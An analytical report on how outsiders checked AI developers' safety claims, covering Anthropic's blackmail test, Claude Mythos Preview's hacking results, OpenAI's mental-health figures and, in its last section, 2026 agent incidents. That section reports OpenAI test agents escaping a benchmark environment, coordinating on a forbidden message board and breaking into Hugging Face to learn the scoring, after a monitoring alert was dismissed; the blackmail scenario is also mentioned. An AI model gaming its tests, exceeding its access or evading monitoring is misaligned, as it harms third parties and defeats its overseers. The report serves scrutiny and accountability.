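The most direct evidence on the marketing explanation would be Anthropic's internal messages about whether to publish the result. An experiment could show business customers either the blackmail story or an ordinary product story, then ask how capable they thought the model was, how far they trusted the company and whether they would buy from it. If the blackmail story raised all three, the marketing explanation would look much stronger. An evaluator with access to unpublished tests could also check whether Anthropic holds back failures that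 make a model look weak or its staff careless.

A disclosure that serves the developer's interests can still be accurate. The motive also matters less here than in the espionage case, because outsiders can rerun the blackmail test.

### Will companies stop telling?

Goldman worried that the backlash would make other developers less open about their own models. This is plausible, but Goldman's examples don't show it happening, because both predate the blackmail headlines. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one.

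The coverage did not stop Anthropic from publishing the larger study a month later, or from still reporting on the scenario in 2026. But Anthropic had built its reputation on this kind of disclosure, so other companies might react differently. By September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was describing AI companies as panicking about public dislike of AI. That gives them a reason to withhold bad results, although the dislike also extends to data centres.

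The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman quotes, argued that the people who need these details are a small group trying to keep track of the technology's risks. A developer could keep publishing for them and accept some bad headlines. If one stopped, outsiders would probably never find out, because they can't count unpublished results. The closest they could come is to compare the number of unflattering findings in other developers' system cards before and after May 2025.

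## A model too dangerous to release: Claude Mythos Preview

Less than a year after publishing the blackmail test, which anyone with a modest budget can rerun, Anthropic issued a much bigger warning about a model that few outsiders could try. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

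Anthropic didn't put the model on sale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

OpenAI set one well-known precedent in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It published a small version at once and larger ones in stages, ending with the full model that November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable, since OpenAI did not know what text on demand would do. Anthropic's fear was much more specific, so it was easier to test by checking whether the flaws existed.

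### The claims and the evidence

That day Anthropic published the announcement, a system card and its security researchers' technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Claim | Evidence offered in April | What outsiders could not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser | A few described examples, and expert checks of 198 reports | Details of the more than 99% of flaws that nobody had patched yet |
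| It was far better than earlier models at writing attacks that use such flaws | 181 working attacks on part of an old version of the Firefox browser, against two for Claude Opus 4.6 | The model itself |
| It found nearly all the flaws without human steering | A description of the set-up and the short instruction it received | The work behind the undisclosed flaws |
| It was too risky for general release | The results above | Any published rule that required this |

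Anthropic extrapolated the figure of "thousands" from 198 reports that contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent contractors the most severe reports first, so these 198 were probably not a random sample. In the announcement, Anthropic left out the condition and wrote that the model "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities".

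The announcement also left out a caveat about one of its three showcase examples, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues say the flaw is not critical and would be hard to use in an attack. As with the espionage report, the company made the stronger claim in its shorter document.

According to the system card, Anthropic ran the Firefox test without some of the browser's normal defences, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, both since patched. When the testers removed those two flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors.

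Carlini and colleagues admitted that secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes of the secret reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can publish the report and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match shows that the company had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that an earlier model would have missed it.

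The decision to withhold the model was harder to check. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models. OpenAI's later warning about Astra did refer to a published threshold.

### Early believers and early sceptics

Some early coverage closely followed Anthropic's announcement. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026) listed the partners in the same order as Anthropic and said they had come together "to reshape cybersecurity". Anthropic had written only that it believed the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity.

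Opinion writers mostly attributed the findings to Anthropic but accepted its conclusion. In the Forbes column *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) used "the company says" for the thousands of flaws, then called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" without attribution. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) was careful to call Anthropic's account a claim. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an undated article from the American think tank CSIS, presents the model's attacks on every major operating system and browser as fact, without attribution.

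The sceptics objected mainly to the missing evidence. *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who accused Anthropic of "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and wondered whether it wanted investment without scrutiny. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a critic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that the role of humans in the tests was unclear. Marcus adds that an AI doesn't need human-level general intelligence to cause harm.

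Khlaaf was right that outsiders could not check most of the flaws. But "purposely" is a claim about motive, and Anthropic had given a good reason to withhold details, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. The technical post was also quite detailed about the flaws Anthropic could discuss.

The following week, in the Guardian technology newsletter *AI companies make powerful tech*, Blake Montgomery warned readers not to get carried away and pointed out that the public couldn't use the model. The newsletter made a small mistake in describing Mythos as a model "focused on cybersecurity". Anthropic calls it general-purpose and says it did not explicitly train the model for hacking.

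Nine days later, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) gave grounds for scepticism with a count of CVEs, entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, did the count. According to daily.dev's summary of the story, which has the same title, 40 entries credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one named Glasswing.

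The public count of flaws was nearly useless as a test of Anthropic's claim, because it would have been tiny whether the claim was true or false. Anthropic had already said that more than 99% of the flaws were unpatched and therefore secret.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released an explainer video within days of the announcement. After critics accused him of exaggerating, he looked back at his coverage in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put the chance that they were right at "50/50".

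| Question | Early news and opinion on Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reporter quote anyone independent? | Marcus quotes a critic, who had not been able to test the model. |
| Does the reporter make clear that the result is the company's own? | Carvão, Willison and Montgomery do. The Tech Outlook credits the announcement to Anthropic but reuses its wording without quotation marks. |
| Does the reporter give the test conditions? | Carvão's sentence about thousands of flaws does not mention the 198 checked reports, and neither does the passage that Willison quotes from Anthropic. |
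| Does the reporter give the main limitation stated in the source? | Montgomery comes closest, by stressing that the public had no access. |
| Did anyone correct the story or follow it up? | Wiblin reconsidered the video, and Garrity kept counting. |

### The government test

The first government check came before the end of April. The UK AI Security Institute had access to the model and ran its own tests, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

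Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover involves 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

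These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Reporters turned this into three different findings:

- Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the Institute's post.
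- Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* told readers that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, although the Institute had not tested it on any.
- Tom Quinn, on the technology site Digit, wrote that the jury was still out. This was the most accurate of the three on defended systems, but the story also said that the model struggled with "real-world" attacks, when the Institute had used simulations.

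Time pressure might explain some of this. Access doesn't, because the Institute's post is public and fairly short.

On 13 May the Institute published results for a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" within a month of its launch.

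Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the industrial result to the version that Glasswing partners had received on 7 April. The Institute's first official test seems to have used an earlier, weaker version. It therefore understated what the partners already had, and anyone who cited it as the measure of Mythos Preview was describing a different version.

### Better at attacking, perhaps not at finding

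Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its review on 11 June. The review separated finding a flaw from writing an attack that uses it, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

The researchers combined about 15 tests of writing attacks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap a little, so the evidence that Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend is stronger than the evidence that it is ahead of GPT-5.5.

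Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and had been released without disaster. They had read the scores correctly, but Epoch AI found two problems with the comparison. Some of the scores came from the early version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, which hid any difference between them.

Epoch's evidence wasn't fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch attributes much of the jump to four sets of tests. Anthropic created one of them and says in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it supported the development of two more, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth was the AI Security Institute's simulations. The Institute's results are therefore especially valuable here, and they support Epoch's finding. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that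 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the Institute's own estimate of the trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Twenty-one large software organisations did publish 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

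Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gives a rough idea of what an older model would have left for Mythos Preview to find. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then produced five supposedly confirmed findings, but only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about neglected software.

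Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same programs and budget, then count the real flaws each one found.

### Counting the flaws

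Anthropic's update of 22 May reported the first large check of the flaws themselves. The model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. They found that 90.6% of these were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

The second figure is well below what the 198 reports in April had suggested. Applying it to all 6,202 still gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so the claim of "thousands" looked right, although reviewers had confirmed only 1,094. Partners reported more than 10,000 others in their own software, but outsiders can't count those.

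The software's maintainers rated fewer of the flaws as severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The comparison covers only flaws with a published maintainer's rating, which may not be typical. Still, it is the second check to suggest that Anthropic's model overrates severity, and it casts some doubt on the advantage that Epoch had identified.

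Garrity's best-known count appeared in November in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed in its public ledger. Poireault (2026) added in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866.

Many of the 4,866 known flaws that appear to be open had already been patched. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), updated a week before VulnCheck's post, reports 629 patched flaws. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sources and explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Almost all of the other 412 patched flaws must be among the 4,866.

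The trend also depends on which measure is used. VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard in September, and guessed that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. The November findings still lead with the lower figure.

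The fix rate depends even more on the denominator. Dividing 217 by 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but most of those findings are candidates that nobody has reported to a maintainer. Maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported. In May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to the dashboard text preserved by the security site Openwall (2026).

Poireault's story contains two mistakes. It describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of 5,276 valid entries, when they are 92% of those and 13% of all findings. Readers can catch this mistake by dividing the two numbers given in the story. The story also wrongly puts the fixed flaws at less than 0.5% of the total.

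Everyone involved had something to sell. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck ends its post by advertising its products. KIberblick then describes its own rival flaw-finding service, which has had 80% of its 120 findings fixed. Both sets of numbers are still useful because anyone can compare them with the public dashboard.

VulnCheck's criticism about the burden on maintainers holds up better. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human review before each report meant Anthropic did not "flood maintainers". By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone to maintainers without review by an outside firm, some because maintainers had asked for everything. Stenberg examined 34 reports about curl that autumn and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described low-severity ones.

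Anthropic had been fairly open about the problem. It wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it lacked people to check them. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company lowered three of its published totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

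The dashboard's best-sounding figure, a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts as true positives flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. VulnCheck found the rate suspicious for this reason, although Anthropic states the definition on the same page.

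### From two weeks to seven months

| Claim | Main checks, with time since 7 April | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leap in writing attacks | AI Security Institute, under a month and again after 36 days; Epoch AI, 65 days | Confirmed in tests, but not against well-defended systems |
| A leap in finding flaws | Curl's maintainer, 34 days; Epoch AI, 65 days | Open, because nobody has compared models on equal budgets |
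| Thousands of serious flaws | Anthropic's contractors, 45 days; Garrity, 154 days; VulnCheck, 216 days | Thousands of real flaws confirmed, but fewer of them serious than the model's ratings implied |
| Almost no human steering | None for the flaws in real software | Open, though the Institute saw the model work alone in simulations |
| Too risky for general release | None possible so far | Open |

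The Institute could test the model quickly because Anthropic gave it access. The count of flaws took months because maintainers had to receive, judge and patch each one before the details became public. A newsroom with unlimited time could not have shortened that by much, but it could have told readers in April that "thousands" came from a sample of 198, and followed up on the story in June and November.

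The last claim may never be properly checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in April 2026. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and presents this as evidence against the "danger narrative". The low number could equally mean that maintainers patched the flaws in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

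## A reassuring result: OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Less than six months before Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, a model few people could try, OpenAI made a reassuring claim about ChatGPT, which almost anyone could use. It announced that an updated model had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory answers to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI published the figures on 27 October in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). At the time, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, were suing the company, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. On 14 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions.

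### The numbers in the post

OpenAI had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October. The post covers three kinds of conversation and measures the improvement in three ways.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Reduction in unsatisfactory answers in live use, against the GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
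| Reduction according to clinicians, against the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on hard test conversations, August version and update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The shares are small, but ChatGPT has a great many users, and 0.15% of every 100 million is 150,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI called the shares initial estimates that might change materially.

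The post also explained why its figures are uncertain. Suppose that ten users in 10,000 are in a crisis, and that a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That adds about ten false alarms, so more than half of the people it flags are not in a crisis. The post doesn't give the error rate of OpenAI's own detector.

An answer was "unsatisfactory" if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations. That could presumably include both an answer that encourages a delusion and one that responds to it kindly but does not suggest professional help. The post does not separate serious failures from minor ones.

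OpenAI set this standard itself, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned OpenAI's rules. Another language model graded the answers in the hard test conversations.

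The clinicians' ratings are therefore the most informative of the three measures, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose what they saw. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two clinicians who each approved 70% of answers at random would agree 58% of the time.

### What a 65% reduction leaves out

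OpenAI published how much unsatisfactory answers fell in live use, but not their rate before or after. Suppose ChatGPT has 100,000 sensitive conversations in a week. If the old model handled 1% of them badly, a 65% reduction takes the number from 1,000 to 350. If it handled 20% badly, the same reduction still leaves 7,000.

The choice of conversations matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 are hard. The old model fails 50% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. The new model fails 10% of the hard ones and still fails 1% of the rest.

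- On the hard conversations, failures fall from 500 to 100, a reduction of 80%.
- On all 100,000, they fall from 1,490 to 1,090, a reduction of 27%.

OpenAI's 65% figure for psychosis and mania applied to "challenging conversations" in live use. In the post, OpenAI does not say how it chose these conversations or how many it graded.

The test conversations were even more selective. According to the addendum, OpenAI built its tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, and OpenAI warned in both documents that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. But choosing cases this way puts the old model at a disadvantage. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different prompts, would still have scored better.

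The improvement from the same update varies widely depending on how it is measured. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by about 89% on the test conversations (from 73% to 8%), by 65% in live use, and by 39% in the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o. The addendum also includes two self-harm tests on which scores rose from 87% to 93% and from 80.5% to 89%, both smaller gains than the one in the post.

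In all three areas, the update improved more on the August GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o. This may be because GPT-5 was worse in August than the model it had replaced. These figures can't settle the question, because OpenAI made one comparison on live conversations and the other on hard ones. Neither document compares GPT-4o with the August version directly.

### How reporters used the figures

Investing.com's same-day story, *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* (2025), opened with the 65–80% reduction as fact and called the answers "inappropriate", which is stronger than "not fully compliant". Shafaq News' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to handle sensitive conversations “safely”* (2025) gave only the top of the range, "up to 80%", which applies only to emotional reliance. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) said OpenAI had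 "designed" the upgrades to achieve the reduction, presenting a reported result as an aim.

Two technology sites gave more detail. heise online's *OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* reported that the update was not an entirely new model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* listed the test scores and added history of its own, contrasting the update with OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more human-like.

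The newsletter Deepfake Watch was more critical and pointed out that nobody could tell whether the number of affected users was rising or falling. It quoted Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI.

| Question | Coverage of OpenAI's figures |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reporter quote anyone independent? | Investing.com, Shafaq News and eWeek open with OpenAI's account alone. Deepfake Watch quotes Adler. |
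| Does the reporter make clear that the result is the company's own? | Shafaq News, eWeek and heise online do. Investing.com's first sentence does not. |
| Does the reporter give the test conditions? | Partly. The Decoder gives the scores before and after the update, but its summary of them does not mention how OpenAI chose the conversations. |
| Does the reporter give the main limitation stated in the source? | Not in the openings of the first three stories, nor in The Decoder's summary of the scores. |
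| Did anyone correct the story or follow it up? | Deepfake Watch asked about the missing trend. |

Any reporter could have asked "65% of what?", but only OpenAI could answer, from its records of private conversations.

Adler argued in a *New York Times* essay that OpenAI should publish more. The Indian newspaper DT Next ran an edited version as *Moral hazard*. He doubted Altman's assurance and wanted OpenAI to prove it, perhaps with quarterly reports on mental health risks like those social media companies issue on other kinds of harm. He welcomed the October figures as a small step but objected that they included no earlier rates.

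The objection applies only to the shares of users, because OpenAI did compare the model's answers with those from August. Quarterly reports would also need a stable method. OpenAI warned that its measuring tools change, so later figures might not be comparable with these. It could deal with that by running the old and new methods side by side for one quarter.

### Outside tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published much less flattering test results on the day of Altman's post. CCDH researchers sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with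 9% for GPT-4o.

The second difference is far too large to be chance, but the first is less certain. Assuming the answers are independent, two equally safe models would show a gap at least as big as the first about one time in seven. The opening of Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, "It's official", is therefore rather too strong. Reporters can pass on campaign groups' announcements just as uncritically as those of AI developers.

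Quinn's story has no reply from OpenAI to the study, and OpenAI's two documents of 27 October do not mention it. They do give the date of the update as 3 October, which bears on the study because CCDH published its results only 11 days later and may well have tested the earlier version.

CCDH also used a different standard. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models to refuse risky requests outright. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the new approach aims for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. An answer that gives some information with a warning might therefore pass OpenAI's grader but count as harmful to CCDH, which dismissed such warnings as a "token gesture". MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that CCDH considered the old refusals more effective and wanted European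 regulators to step in.

The two results are compatible, because GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o in August and much better by late October. That would also fit the pattern in OpenAI's percentages. An easy way to find out would be to run CCDH's 120 prompts on all three versions, with graders who didn't know which model had written each answer. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT lab found the new model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises. This is useful outside support for OpenAI, though the same lab had worked with the company on an earlier study of heavy users. That study led safety researchers to suggest break reminders for people in very long sessions. OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Three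 employees said that some colleagues had thought the study too small and poorly designed.

In May 2026 OpenAI described another improvement, "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over many messages. Its evidence again included internal testing. OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of figures on the share of users in distress, which would show the trend Adler asked for.

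### From safety claims to consumer law

On 14 October 2026, almost a year after the post, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press story *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

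No court has tested these allegations. Some of the evidence is also untested, because Iowa's petition cites other lawsuits, brought by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The eight suits are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be, because the states share the same lawyers and the complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

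According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. Their examples of false reassurance include OpenAI's non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age rating of its app. The October 2025 percentages are not among those examples.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some states also want to restrict self-improving AI models until someone can show that they are aligned with human values.

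Florida had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's summary of the complaint. California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to an AP story carried by Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Reporters need the same care with these announcements as with OpenAI's. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's release, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, presents the deception as fact. AP's headline uses the word "saying" to attribute the claim to the states.

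The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency had sent formal demands to the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises the details, most of which came from one unnamed person. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC reportedly also plans to make executives testify. It seems mainly interested in incidents involving AI agents, and nothing reported so far connects the inquiry to the distress figures.

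The legal standard would suit those figures well, though. The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that under FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Thirteen days before OpenAI published any numbers, Altman claimed it had mitigated serious mental health problems. The gap would not matter if the company already had good evidence when he made the claim, and an investigator could ask to see that evidence.

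A reporter can ask too, but OpenAI is free to ignore the question. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* suggests that outsiders often get no answer even when they report harmful content. A regulator with a formal demand, or a state with a lawsuit, can compel a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. For the October figures, the most useful records would be:

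- the number of unsatisfactory answers in live use before and after the update, sorted by severity;
- the rules for choosing the "challenging" conversations, with a sample stripped of personal details;
- results for GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 on the same conversations;
- monthly estimates of affected users, and any tests that OpenAI ran but did not publish.

Embedded evaluators could see some of this by agreement, but only a legal order works without the company's consent.

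Court cases are slow, however, and a ruling on whether OpenAI misled consumers might not establish whether its figures are true or its product is safe. A company can mislead people with a true but selective number, or make an unsupported claim about a safe product. Companies can also ask judges to keep documents confidential, or settle. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media with an $18 billion settlement that also covered claims by nearly every state. If OpenAI settles before trial, its records on users in distress may never become public.

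## When the company is the main witness: the AI agent incidents of 2026

Only OpenAI could read the conversations behind its figures on users in distress. In 2026 reporters faced a similar problem with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had acted on other organisations' real systems, and the two companies held most of the evidence, including transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. This time, though, the affected organisations sometimes had their own records.

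### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. The company blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

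On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing them, with some safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers. It called these findings preliminary.

Much more came out over the next five weeks. OpenAI updated its post, spoke at the Black Hat security conference and published a technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day as that report.

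| Date | What came out |
| --- | --- |
| 28 July | The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Models had also entered four accounts at other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. |
| 5 August | Agents had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. They had used such boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems had continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. |
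| 26 August (OpenAI) | A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. |
| 26 August (Wijk and colleagues) | About 1,200 agents had used the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. |

Readers of the July post could easily mistake who had caught the agents. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and also that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams made contact. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been aware of the hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the June alert. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report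 into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, traced the missed warnings to late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board.

None of this makes the July sentence false, because OpenAI gave no date for its discovery. But anyone who repeated that sentence on its own would have given the company too much credit.

Jackson and Ford also wrote that the 700 agents attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers". They were repeating OpenAI's explanation from July, which the inquiry they were reporting on had just revised.

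Some early coverage took its framing from OpenAI, whose headline said that it had partnered with Hugging Face to address a security incident. The next day, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* that both companies were investigating. That headline does not indicate that one company's models had attacked the other. SecurityBrief ran the same text in its British and American editions.

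Hugging Face was valuable as a second witness because Axios could compare OpenAI's statement with what Hugging Face had already published, and outside researchers could check OpenAI's account against Hugging Face's records. OpenAI told the researchers that the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this. But Hugging Face could not know that the intruders came from a test, or that OpenAI's staff had seen a warning two weeks earlier.

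### What METR was allowed to see

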